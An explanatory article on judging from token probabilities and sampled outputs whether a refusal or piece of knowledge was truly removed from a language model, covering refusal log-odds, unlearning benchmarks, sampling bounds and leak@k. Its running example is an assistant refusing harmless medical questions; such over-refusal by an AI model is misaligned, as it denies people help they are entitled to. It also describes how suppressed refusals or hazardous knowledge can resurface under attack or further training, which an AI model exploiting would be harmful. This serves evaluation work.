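# What token probabilities can and cannot reveal about whether a behavior was removed

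## What it means to say that a behavior was removed

Behavior removal is the practice of changing a trained language model so that it stops doing something it used to do, such as reciting a private person's details, giving instructions for a weapon, deceiving a user or refusing a request. Developers make the change with further training or by directly altering the model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets and that determine what the model computes. The original model is the model before the change, which still shows the behavior, and the edited model is the model after it. The easiest way to check whether the change worked is to measure the probability of particular words. For example, if the original model opened its refusals with "Sorry", developers can measure how likely the edited model is to write "Sorry" in response to the same requests. Whether a very low probability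 means that the behavior is gone depends on where word probabilities come from and on what the developer means by "gone".

### How a model arrives at its next word

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. These raw scores, called logits, can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The resulting probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary, form the next-token distribution.

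Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy case with a vocabulary of four words and the text "So long and thanks for":

| Next token | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, because e raised to any power is positive. "The refusal tokens are gone" can therefore only mean that their probability is below some small threshold, which has to be stated. The probabilities also sum to 1, so a token's probability can fall because another token's logit rose. If further training raised the logit of "all" from 1.2 to 5.2 and left the other three logits unchanged, the probability of "that" would fall from 0.08 to about 0.003.

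The model still has to choose a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, so in the toy case it always writes "all", and the output never shows that "that" had an 8% chance. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and would write "that" about once in twelve tries. Sampling often uses a temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the chance of "that" drops to 2%, and at 0.1 it rounds to zero. The same weights can therefore make a behavior seem removed or still present, depending on a setting unrelated to any edit. The model then appends the chosen token to the text and computes a new distribution for the next position.

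The logits come at the end of a long computation. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, describe the vector at each token position as a residual stream: every layer reads from it and adds its own result back in. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, layer ℓ does this:

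h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention(ℓ) + feedforward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feedforward part works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the output matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The products are the logits. In Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the stream is a vector of 16,384 numbers, and the model has 126 layers and produces logits for about 128,000 tokens. The model thus computes the whole next-token distribution from the final vector, so an earlier layer's computation affects the distribution only if it changes that vector.

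### Refusal as a disposition

One distribution shows what a model does with one text, whereas refusal is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions hold now. A glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a disposition has a stimulus condition (the glass is struck) and a manifestation (it shatters), and everyday words such as "fragile" leave both unstated.

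The word "refusal" also leaves the conditions for the behavior unstated. A chat model that answers every question about cooking can still be disposed to refuse certain kinds of requests. The medical models in *MedRiskEval* (2025) refused nearly all the unsafe prompts in a mixed set of 450. The 72 models in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) refused, on average, only 11.9% of harmless instructions to a robotic health attendant. The conditions can also include instructions that come before the user's request. *EigenBench* (2025), which looks for dispositions that persist across prompts, scored five models on their values while each played five personas. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model for 21%.

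A claim that a behavior was removed also needs to specify what counts as that behavior. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), another language model judges whether a reply is a refusal, and its instructions describe direct refusals, with phrases such as "I'm sorry, I can't do that". *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental health conversations, also counts replies that steer the user to another topic without openly declining. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) uses the term most broadly, since a model can over-refuse while answering if it repeatedly mislabels cancer-treatment recommendations that have partial support. An edit could eliminate direct refusals and leave the other two kinds unchanged.

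A developer's assistant, for example, refuses harmless medical questions, which is a well-documented fault. *CLINIC* (2025) tests for it with valid clinical questions that contain alarming phrases such as "kill cancer cells", and several models refuse some of them. The developer trains the assistant to answer such questions, perhaps by rewarding helpful replies and penalizing refusals, and then checks the token probabilities at the first position of its replies to a set of test questions. "I" and "Sorry", the tokens that used to open its refusals, now have almost no probability there. The refusal log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the refusal tokens' total probability to that of all other tokens, expresses this as one number. The developer reports that the refusals have been removed.

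The developer set out to remove only whatever makes the assistant refuse harmless medical questions. The assistant still needs the ability to refuse, because it should turn down someone who asks how to poison a relative.

A behavior that no longer appears in a model's output may not be gone. Philosophers discuss the similar case of a fragile glass wrapped in packing material. The glass doesn't break when struck, because the packing blocks the process that would lead from the blow to the breakage, but the glass itself is unchanged. Some philosophers hold that the wrapped glass is still disposed to break when struck, others that it is disposed to break only when struck without the packing. Both sides accept that the glass will break under a blow once someone takes the packing off, and this matters more to the developer than the dispute. An edit that works like the packing suppresses the behavior,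 keeping it out of the output but leaving the internal computation that leads from request to refusal, whereas an edit that removes the behavior leaves no such computation.

### Three claims behind one word

"We removed the refusals" can mean that the model no longer refuses the tested prompts. Running those prompts is enough to check this, and an engineer needs nothing more to compare two training runs or confirm that a reported problem no longer occurs.

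Showing that the behavior is absent on the tested prompts is not enough for a hospital that puts the assistant in front of patients. It needs the stronger claim that the behavior is absent on all the prompts that will occur. For *HealMed* (2026), researchers asked four commercial models open-ended medical questions in nine languages and counted explicit refusals. They found none in English, German or Spanish, but OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 1.5% of the questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. A developer who had tested GPT-4o only in English could have reported zero refusals in good faith, and a clinic with Zulu-speaking patients would have found some within the first few hundred questions. The same can happen when a question is reworded in the same language. In *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues warn that an edit may change a model's outputs only for a particular question and others close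 to it. No test covers every future prompt, so a claim about use always depends on an argument that the tested prompts resemble the future ones.

The strongest claim is that the model no longer contains the mechanism that produced the behavior. The hospital arguably doesn't need this to be true, provided that the weights stay fixed and the tests cover its patients well. A company that publishes the weights, or lets customers train the assistant further, does need it to be true, because other people will change the edited model. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that capabilities left inside a model can resurface through anomalies, attacks or modifications after deployment. If medical refusals resurfaced, a customer would be annoyed, but the return of dangerous knowledge would be worse. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues,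 2024) argues for deleting such knowledge because attackers can trick a model past its training to refuse, but can't extract knowledge the model lacks.

People who want their data out of a model also need a version of the bold claim. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) says that these data owners expect the model not to repeat the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was ever in the training data. The last expectation matters when a patient's record is used to train a diagnostic model, because inclusion alone may link the patient to a disease.

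If the mechanism that produced a behavior is gone, the behavior should be rare on any prompt. But finding that the behavior is rare doesn't show that the mechanism is gone, because an edit that only suppresses the behavior might work on every question that patients ever type.

### What real absence looks like

To judge whether machinery is gone, we need some idea of a model that never had it, which research on unlearning provides. Unlearning means training a model to lose chosen knowledge or behavior while keeping the rest. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples on which it should stay the same. For the medical assistant, the forget set would be harmless medical questions paired with the refusals the model used to give. The retain set would include ordinary conversation and the harmful requests that the model must still refuse.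 The field grew out of privacy law, where the aim is to undo the influence of particular data, and researchers later used its methods to remove unwanted capabilities.

The surest way to unlearn something is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on everything but the forget set. This is too expensive to repeat for every request, so developers edit the existing model instead. Researchers can retrain once on a modest scale to produce a reference model, which is a model trained without the data that produced the behavior. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, call such a model the gold standard for unlearning and say the goal is an edited model indistinguishable from it.

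The standard for removal should be the reference model's probability, not zero. A reference model will guess some forgotten facts correctly by luck, and it may well write "Sorry" occasionally, since ordinary text contains many apologies. An edited model that falls far below that level is therefore suspicious. Lee, Huang and colleagues describe two ways in which an edit can fail to hide that a text was in the training data. In under-unlearning, the text remains too probable. In over-unlearning, it becomes much less probable than comparable text the model has never seen, which reveals the deletion. By the same reasoning, a probability of "Sorry" well below the reference model's would suggest that something is suppressing it.

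For refusal, a true reference model is hard to obtain. Nobody keeps a list of the training examples that taught an assistant to refuse requests containing the word "kill", and the same examples may have taught it to refuse people who want to poison someone. Maini and colleagues also cite a result that in certain scenarios no audit can establish unlearning, even with the full training record. Much of the measured evidence therefore comes from benchmarks in which the material to forget is clearly marked.

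TOFU consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. Researchers train a model on all the pairs, then try to make it forget those about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the invented authors appear in no other training data, a model trained only on the remaining pairs serves as a clean reference.

MUSE uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Besides the data owner's three expectations, it covers three of the deployer's, which are that the model stays generally useful, copes with large forget sets and withstands successive deletion requests. Of the eight unlearning methods tested, most reduced recitation and recall to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage of what had been in the training data.

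The published version of WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which serve as a proxy for knowledge too hazardous to publish. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score does not show that the model could combine what it knows to do so.

A multiple-choice answer is still an output, so a model that retains knowledge but suppresses it can also score low. Four tests go beyond scoring the model's answers. The logit lens applies the model's own output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which gives the token probabilities the model would produce if it stopped there. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the edited model's activations (the vectors it computes while processing an input) to predict some property, such as whether the original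 model would have refused the request. A relearning test trains the edited model a little further and measures how quickly the behavior returns. Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another run, or from another model, and measures how much the output changes.

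## Measuring refusal from the next token

The developer of the medical assistant concluded from one number, the refusal log-odds, that the refusals were gone. This number takes very little compute, because it requires only one next-token distribution per prompt and the model doesn't have to write an answer. How well it tracks refusal depends on which tokens the developer counts, where in the text the developer measures their probabilities, and what format the prompt asks for.

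### How to compute the refusal log-odds

The developer first runs the original model on prompts that it refuses and records how the refusals begin. Chat models tend to begin refusals in only a few ways. Llama-3 8B Instruct usually starts with "I", as in "I cannot". In *SDialog* (2025), that token has a probability of about 0.95 on harmful requests, while the most likely first token on harmless requests, "Here", averages 0.26.

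The opening words of a refusal vary with the model and the reason for refusing. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B starts with "as" or "there" when it declines questions it can't answer. A token list compiled from refusals of harmful requests could therefore miss a medical assistant's refusals, since the assistant may say it doesn't know the answer instead of objecting to the request.

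The developer then takes the next-token distribution at the point where the answer begins, after the user's text and the formatting that follows it, and adds up the probabilities of the refusal tokens. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, turned this sum into log-odds:

P(refusal) = the sum of the probabilities of all refusal tokens

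refusal log-odds = log [ P(refusal) / (1 − P(refusal)) ]

The log-odds are zero when the refusal tokens hold exactly half the probability, positive when they hold more and negative when they hold less. The logarithm also spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. A fall in P(refusal) from 0.01 to 0.0001 is a small change in probability, but it lowers the log-odds from −4.6 to −9.2. Arditi and colleagues presented the measure as a substitute that takes less computation. They wrote that the most accurate test is to generate the full answer and judge whether it is a refusal.

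The term "refusal token" has a second meaning. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) use it for a special marker that developers put in front of every refusal in the training data, so that the model learns to produce the marker before it refuses. They warn that even this training does not guarantee a link between the marker and an actual refusal.

### How well the number tracks refusal

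The last step of the procedure is to compare the reading with full answers. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) did this with open-ended versions of the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge. With Llama-3.1-8B, "I" opened 99.5% of 3,713 refusals and only 1.7% of 32,967 other answers. Because the other answers far outnumbered the refusals, about 13% of all answers starting with "I" were not refusals. Qwen3-8B refused much less often. Its refusal tokens, "I" and "As", opened 94.4% of its refusals and 0.8% of its other answers, and about 40% of answers with those openings were not refusals.

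This problem gets worse when an edit makes refusals rare, because ordinary answers such as "I recommend plenty of fluids" then account for more of the remaining probability on "I". The 99.5% figure is also partly a result of how the researchers identified refusals. They searched for phrases such as "I cannot", so a refusal worded differently counted as a non-refusal.

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used a broader definition of refusal that included redirections and partial refusals as well as direct ones. They labeled 11,000 full answers from Llama-3.2-3B and compared the labels with the probability of the phrase "I can't". The phrase covered about 88% of the refusals, but its probability separated refused prompts from answered ones only moderately well. When one prompt of each kind is picked at random, the phrase is more probable for the refused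 prompt about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Habibi and colleagues also report that the phrase's log-probability was low even on prompts that the model refused. In one of their fitted models, the cutoff between refusing and answering was about −28, a probability of less than one in a trillion. That is strangely low for a phrase that covers most refusals, and it may be partly due to how they fitted the cutoff. Still, it is a good reason not to call a refusal probability "almost zero" without giving the original model's figure on the same prompts.

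A single token such as "I" can't distinguish "I cannot" from "I recommend". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) deals with this by scoring whole phrases. The probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed after the tokens before it:

P("I cannot") = P("I") × P("cannot", given "I")

Adding up the phrases' probabilities gives a total refusal probability, as long as no phrase on the list is the beginning of another, because that would count some answers twice. This total is more specific than a single token's probability, but the list still has to contain the words the model uses.

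### Refusals that move outside the token set

The refusal log-odds compare the refusal tokens with the whole of the remaining vocabulary. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compare them with a second list instead, made up of tokens that typically begin a compliant answer:

refusal evidence = log (sum of e^logit over refusal tokens) − log (sum of e^logit over compliance tokens)

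The softmax would divide both sums by the same number, which cancels, so the score equals log [ P(refusal) / P(compliance) ]. Tokens outside both lists don't affect the score. Weng and colleagues repeated their main analyses with three other token sets, two of them drawn from the models' own answers, and the main patterns held.

An invented example shows what can go wrong with either score. Suppose the medical assistant gives these probabilities for the first token of its answer to a harmless question about a drug:

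| | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal tokens ("I", "Sorry") | 0.70 | 0.002 |
| Compliance tokens ("Yes", "The", "Here") | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| All other tokens | 0.05 | 0.898 |
| Refusal log-odds | 0.85 | −6.2 |
| Refusal evidence | 1.0 | −3.9 |

Both scores fall steeply, but most of the edited model's answers now begin "That is a question for your doctor," which gives the patient no more help than before. The model still refuses, but in words outside the set, so a developer who saw only the last two rows would wrongly report a success. Training could easily have this effect if it penalized the standard refusal phrases, because the model can avoid the penalty either by answering or by rewording the refusal.

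The third row of the table shows the problem. The refusal tokens lost almost 0.70 of the probability and the compliance tokens gained none of it, so about 0.90 is now on tokens that the developer never classified. That alone doesn't prove that the model is refusing, since helpful answers can begin in many ways. To find out, the developer should look up the most probable unclassified tokens and read the answers that follow them.

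Refusals like the one in the example are common even in models that nobody has edited to avoid the standard phrases. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) collects 8,512 refusals from seven models, identified by a panel of three classifiers, and compares their openings with a list of refusal phrases partly tailored to each model. The list missed 715 refusals, or about 8%. Of these, 37% began by deflecting ("I'm here to provide factual information") and 26% by criticizing the request. Another 25% were explicit refusals in unlisted words, such as "No, I cannot". In 31 cases the model began by offering help and refused later, typically about 22 tokens into the answer.

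The list missed 20% of the refusals from Qwen2.5-7B but under 3% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. The miss rate probably depends on the prompts too. On one set of plainly harmful requests, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals opened with "I'm sorry, but I". A developer who chose and tested the tokens on requests like these would expect the list to catch nearly every refusal, but it could miss many refusals of borderline requests, which are closer to what a medical assistant refuses by mistake.

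Temperature also changes the wording of refusals. Howard and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen2.5-7B to harmful prompts that it refused under greedy decoding. As they raised the temperature from 1 to 2, the share of samples with a standard refusal opening fell from 72.5% to 47.3%. The share of coherent answers that didn't refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. Someone counting standard openings would have concluded that about a third of the refusals had disappeared, when most had only changed their wording.

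### When the first token and the answer disagree

Researchers who score models on multiple-choice tests have run into a similar problem. A common shortcut is to take the option letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared this shortcut with the text that six models wrote. They used 414 survey questions on public issues, each asked ten times with the options in different orders. The most probable letter and the written answer disagreed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% of the time for the largest.

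Refusals caused a large part of the disagreement. The first-token method always yields a letter, even if the model is about to write that it has no opinion. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in the "moral scenarios" category, but the first-token method still gave it a score. Asking more firmly for a single letter reduced the disagreement in five of the six models. Showing the models a sample answer often increased the disagreement. After an example that ended in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time.

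Some of the disagreement between first-token probabilities and written answers comes from reading the wrong token position. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found mismatch rates on MMLU from 10.2% for a Mistral model to 56.8% for Gemma 7B. Gemma usually began with "Answer:" before giving its letter, and the Llama 2 models always began with a space. Reading a later token made the first-token method slightly more consistent, but still less consistent than the written answers.

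*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) names two kinds of failure. In first-token misalignment, the model opens with something other than an option letter. In first-token misinterpretation, it opens with a letter that means something else, as in "A possible answer could be C". Measuring refusal from a list of opening tokens has both problems. It misses the refusal "That is a question for your doctor" because the opening isn't listed, and it counts "I can help you with that" as a refusal because the opening is.

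The 2024 error rates come from models that are now old, and the larger models did better even then, so these rates are a poor guide to current models. A separate weakness is that changing the first token may not change the rest of the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) took factual questions that models had answered wrongly and intervened inside the models to restore the correct first token. This succeeded in 82.7% to 92.5% of cases, but the full answer was correct in only 30.5% to 38.0%. If refusal behaves the same way, an edit could change how an answer begins, but the model could still refuse a sentence later.

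### The same question in two formats

In the doctor example, the model refuses but the measurement doesn't detect it. A measurement can also be correct for the tested prompts and still mislead, because those prompts don't trigger the refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues studied such a case in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, without editing either model's weights.

The researchers gave each model the WMDP questions in two formats. The multiple-choice prompts listed four options and told the model to output only a letter. For the open-ended prompts, they removed the options and reworded 830 questions that made no sense without them. Llama answered each open-ended question ten times and Qwen eight times. Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%.

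The same questions almost never led to a refusal when asked as multiple choice, even those that Llama had refused in at least six of its ten open-ended attempts. The model chose the correct letter about as often on those questions as on the ones it never refused, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the open-ended refusals. For multiple choice, unlike for the open-ended questions, the researchers looked only at the single most probable token, which would hide a refusal token with a probability of, say, 0.2. But on the often-refused questions that Llama answered correctly, the refusal token's probability was below 0.01, so sampling would also have produced few refusals.

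To see where the two formats differ, the researchers estimated token probabilities at each layer with the tuned lens, a trained variant of the logit lens. In the multiple-choice format, the correct letter's probability jumped within a few layers, while the refusal token's probability stayed near zero throughout. In the open-ended format, the refusal token's probability rose gradually over many layers, and rose more on questions the model often refused.

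| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers where the answer letter emerges (multiple choice) | 15–18 | 22–25 |
| Layers where the refusal token builds up (open-ended) | 11–25 | 16–35 |

A second measurement used the vectors in the residual stream. The researchers separately averaged the vectors for prompts that a model refused and prompts that it answered, then subtracted one average from the other to get the "refusal direction". They used cosine similarity to measure how closely each question's vector pointed in that direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

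At layer 11 of Llama, questions that the model usually refused had a similarity to the refusal direction of about 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended format. In the multiple-choice format, the same questions scored about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. Plainly harmful prompts scored about 0.34, so even the open-ended questions were only weakly aligned with the refusal direction. The drop to 0.035 appears well before the final layer, so by this measure the multiple-choice format prevents much of the refusal signal from forming, rather than just hiding a full-strength signal at the output.

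The researchers also tested whether choosing a letter suppresses refusal. Attention in each layer consists of several units called heads. They identified the ten heads in Llama that contributed most to the logits of A, B, C and D, and disabled them on questions that the model usually refused when open-ended but answered correctly as multiple choice. The correct letter's probability fell from about 0.77 to about 0.65, and the refusal token's rose from about 0.008 to 0.05. Disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect.

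This is good evidence that the letter heads help suppress the refusal token, but the effect is limited, since the model still answered with a letter most of the time. Because probabilities sum to 1, the refusal token would also have gained some probability when the letters lost it, even if nothing inside the model had moved toward refusal. The refusal token's logits would help separate these two explanations.

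The cause was the instruction to reply with only a letter. When the researchers showed Llama the question and its options without that instruction, the refusal token had a probability of about 0.5 on questions the model usually refused. Adding the instruction cut this to about 0.05, regardless of where it appeared in the prompt or which of three wordings they used. When they instead stated only that the question was multiple-choice, the probability was between 0.34 and 0.52.

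The results for Qwen3-8B are weaker. The letter instruction had the same effect as in Llama, but the similarities to the refusal direction were close to zero in both formats, and the comparison used only 67 refused questions. Disabling the letter heads barely affected Qwen's choice of letter and did not bring back the refusal token. Both models are small, so how far the internal findings extend to larger ones is unknown.

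A multiple-choice medical exam is therefore a poor test of whether the medical assistant's refusals are gone, because the original model might also answer every question without refusing. A refusal probability near zero on the edited model would then not be evidence that the edit worked, since the exam's format could explain it.

### Checks that make the reading usable

The developer should run the original model on the same prompts, in the form that patients will use. If the original model's log-odds are already low there, the prompts can't reveal a change. The test should also include harmful requests that the assistant must still refuse. If the log-odds fall sharply on those as well, either the edit has damaged those refusals or the model now words all its refusals differently.

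The position where the probability is read needs its own check, especially in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In six Qwen models, Weng and colleagues found that support for refusal built up little during the reasoning, then rose sharply just before the first visible word of the answer. A reading taken where the reasoning starts would miss that rise. Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, avoided the problem by inserting an empty block of reasoning and reading the token after it. This is convenient, but it measures the model without its reasoning, and patients may be using the model with reasoning on. In either case, the developer can generate some answers and confirm that the token predicted at the chosen position is the one the model goes on to write.

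The list of refusal tokens should come from the edited model's answers as well as the original's. Kainan and Zychlinski did without a list by training a simple classifier on the log-probabilities of every possible first token. It scored 0.997 or higher out of 1 at identifying refusals on three small models. But the task was easy, because it mostly involved telling blatantly harmful requests from everyday chat, greetings and thanks. A classifier trained on the original model would also learn that model's openings, so the developer would need to retrain or at least retest it after the edit.

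A developer testing a model on another company's servers may not see the whole distribution. The two commercial models that Kainan and Zychlinski tested returned only the 20 most probable tokens. A refusal token missing from that list has a low probability, but the developer can't tell how low and shouldn't record it as zero.

The most important check is to read full answers from both models, including answers to prompts with very low log-odds, since a reworded refusal would be among them. Software can label most of the answers if people check a sample of its labels. For *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), three researchers labeled 200 answers by hand and compared their majority label with the output of a program that searched for refusal phrases. The two agreed on 80% of the answers, and the program counted more refusals than the researchers. Such a program could count ordinary answers as refusals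 and still miss a refusal like "That is a question for your doctor", so the developer should measure both kinds of error on the edited model's answers.

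## Finding rare behavior in the full output distribution

Reading full answers shows the developer what the edited model usually writes. A hospital network that sends the medical assistant 100,000 questions a day also needs to know about rare refusals, since a refusal that occurs once in 10,000 answers would happen about ten times a day. The output distribution includes these refusals, but a small sample of answers will probably miss them.

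### What a clean set of samples rules out

Suppose the developer samples 1,000 answers and finds no refusals. If the true refusal rate is p and the answers are independent, each answer is clean with probability 1 − p, and the probability that all n answers are clean is:

(1 − p)^n

If a model still refuses at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability that a developer sees no refusals in 1,000 sampled answers is 0.9999^1000, or about 0.90.

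To find out what the clean result does rule out, the developer can solve for the rate at which 1,000 clean answers would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If the refusal rate were above 0.3%, the test would have produced at least one refusal more than 95% of the time. It produced none, which supports a rate below 0.3% at 95% confidence. That still allows up to 300 refusals a day at the hospital network.

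| Clean samples | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 behavior | Upper bound on the rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.01% |

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, use a more general bound that also works when some samples do show the behavior. For S hits in n samples and an accepted error chance of α, it is:

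upper bound = B(1 − α; S + 1, n − S)

B is a quantile of the beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown proportions. With no hits, the distribution's cumulative probability up to x is 1 − (1 − x)^n. Setting that equal to 1 − α gives x = 1 − α^(1/n), the same result as before. One refusal in 1,000 answers would raise the bound from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

The bound applies only when each answer is judged yes or no. For graded scores, such as how much of a secret text an answer repeats, Scholten and colleagues add a margin of √(ln(1/α) / 2n) to the observed share of answers above a threshold. With 1,000 samples, this margin is about 3.9%, even if no answer exceeded the threshold. A developer who can settle on a yes-or-no definition of refusal in advance gets a bound about 13 times tighter from the same answers.

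How the developer spreads the samples over prompts also matters. A thousand answers to one question bound the refusal rate for that question. If the developer instead samples one answer to each of a thousand randomly chosen questions, the results bound the average refusal rate over the pool the questions came from, and that average can be low even if the model refuses a few of the questions every time.

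### Greedy answers and sampled answers

Instead of sampling, many evaluators use greedy decoding, which always produces the same answer to the same prompt, so repeating the test adds no information.

Scholten and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and counted a leak whenever an answer contained the keyword for the question. The model appeared to have forgotten the books under greedy decoding, but some sampled answers were correct. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10%, though the true rates may be lower. Scholten and colleagues also compared unlearning methods on a question from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, and found that methods with identical greedy scores had quite different spreads of scores over 1,024 sampled answers.

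Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using five models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests. With 10,000 samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. For Olmo-3-7B, which had the lowest figures, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

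Part of this rise may come from errors by the automated judge that labeled the answers. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, a request with no harmful answers would have a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 samples. Software that labels refusals has the same problem, so a person should read the rare hits before the developer counts them.

### Leakage over many samples

The rate per answer understates what a persistent user can get, because someone who asks the same question 100 times needs only one answer that leaks. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this with a measure of the same name, the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. When each answer either leaks or doesn't, this is the probability that at least one leaks.

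The simplest way to measure it is to draw k answers and check them, but the result varies a lot from one draw to the next. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead sample a larger number of answers, n = 200, and count the number c that leak. They then calculate what share of all possible groups of k answers would contain at least one leak:

leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 of 200 answers leak, leak@1 is 1%, leak@64 is 54% and leak@128 is 87%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated experiments. For graded scores, the researchers apply the formula at every threshold between 0 and 1 and average the results.

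If none of the 200 answers leaks, the estimate is zero for every k, which can be badly misleading for a single question. Two hundred clean answers only bound the leak rate below about 1.5%, and at that rate the true leak@128 would be 0.85. Averaging over many questions makes such an error less likely, but a zero for one question doesn't prove that the model is safe on that question.

For TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled answers from a small Llama model at temperature 1 without excluding any tokens. They counted an answer as a leak if a second model classified it as implying the correct answer. The last four rows of the table are unlearning methods. NPO (negative preference optimization), for example, trains the model away from the answers to be forgotten by treating them as bad examples.

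| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@64 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.844 | 0.886 |
| Reference model | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.565 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.692 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.496 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.480 | 0.602 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.041 |

The reference model never saw the facts about the authors, yet its score rises from 0.169 to 0.622, so its correct answers must be guesses. NPO's rise from 0.206 to 0.745 therefore doesn't prove that the model retains those facts. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports the same surprising result on TOFU and suggests that the reference model infers answers from similar authors in its training data. Repeated sampling also makes a correct guess more likely. If a question has ten equally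 plausible answers, 128 random guesses will almost certainly include the right one.

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested models on a news article by asking which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. An NPO-trained model wrote nonsense under greedy decoding, but the most revealing of 64 samples contained the correct number, 669. The reference model, which had never seen the article, also produced 669.

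The evidence against NPO is therefore the gap between its score and the reference model's, which is 0.037 at one sample and 0.123 at 128. The original model's gaps are 0.119 and 0.264, so NPO left about 31% of the original excess at one sample and 47% at 128. More sampling does expose knowledge that a single answer misses, but much less than the figure of 0.745 suggests.

RULE-GradDiff has the opposite problem. During training, it repeatedly samples answers from the model and trains it against those that leak, which penalizes lucky guesses along with remembered facts. Its leak@128 is 0.041, while a model that simply didn't know the answers would score about 0.622. The weights may still distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones and steer the model away from it. It may also be that the model has stopped making sensible guesses about these authors.

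Something like the second explanation occurred on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. An NPO-trained model answered open-ended questions with gibberish. When the multiple-choice version included the added option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. Leak@k can't distinguish between the two explanations, so the developer has to read the answers. Either way, a score this low shows that the edited model doesn't behave like a model that never learned the facts.

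The number of samples can also change the conclusion. LoUK scores far below the reference model on leak@1 but almost matches it on leak@128, so it made correct answers rarer without eliminating them. A developer would conclude that LoUK avoids the answers if they reported only leak@1, or that it resembles the reference model if they reported only leak@128.

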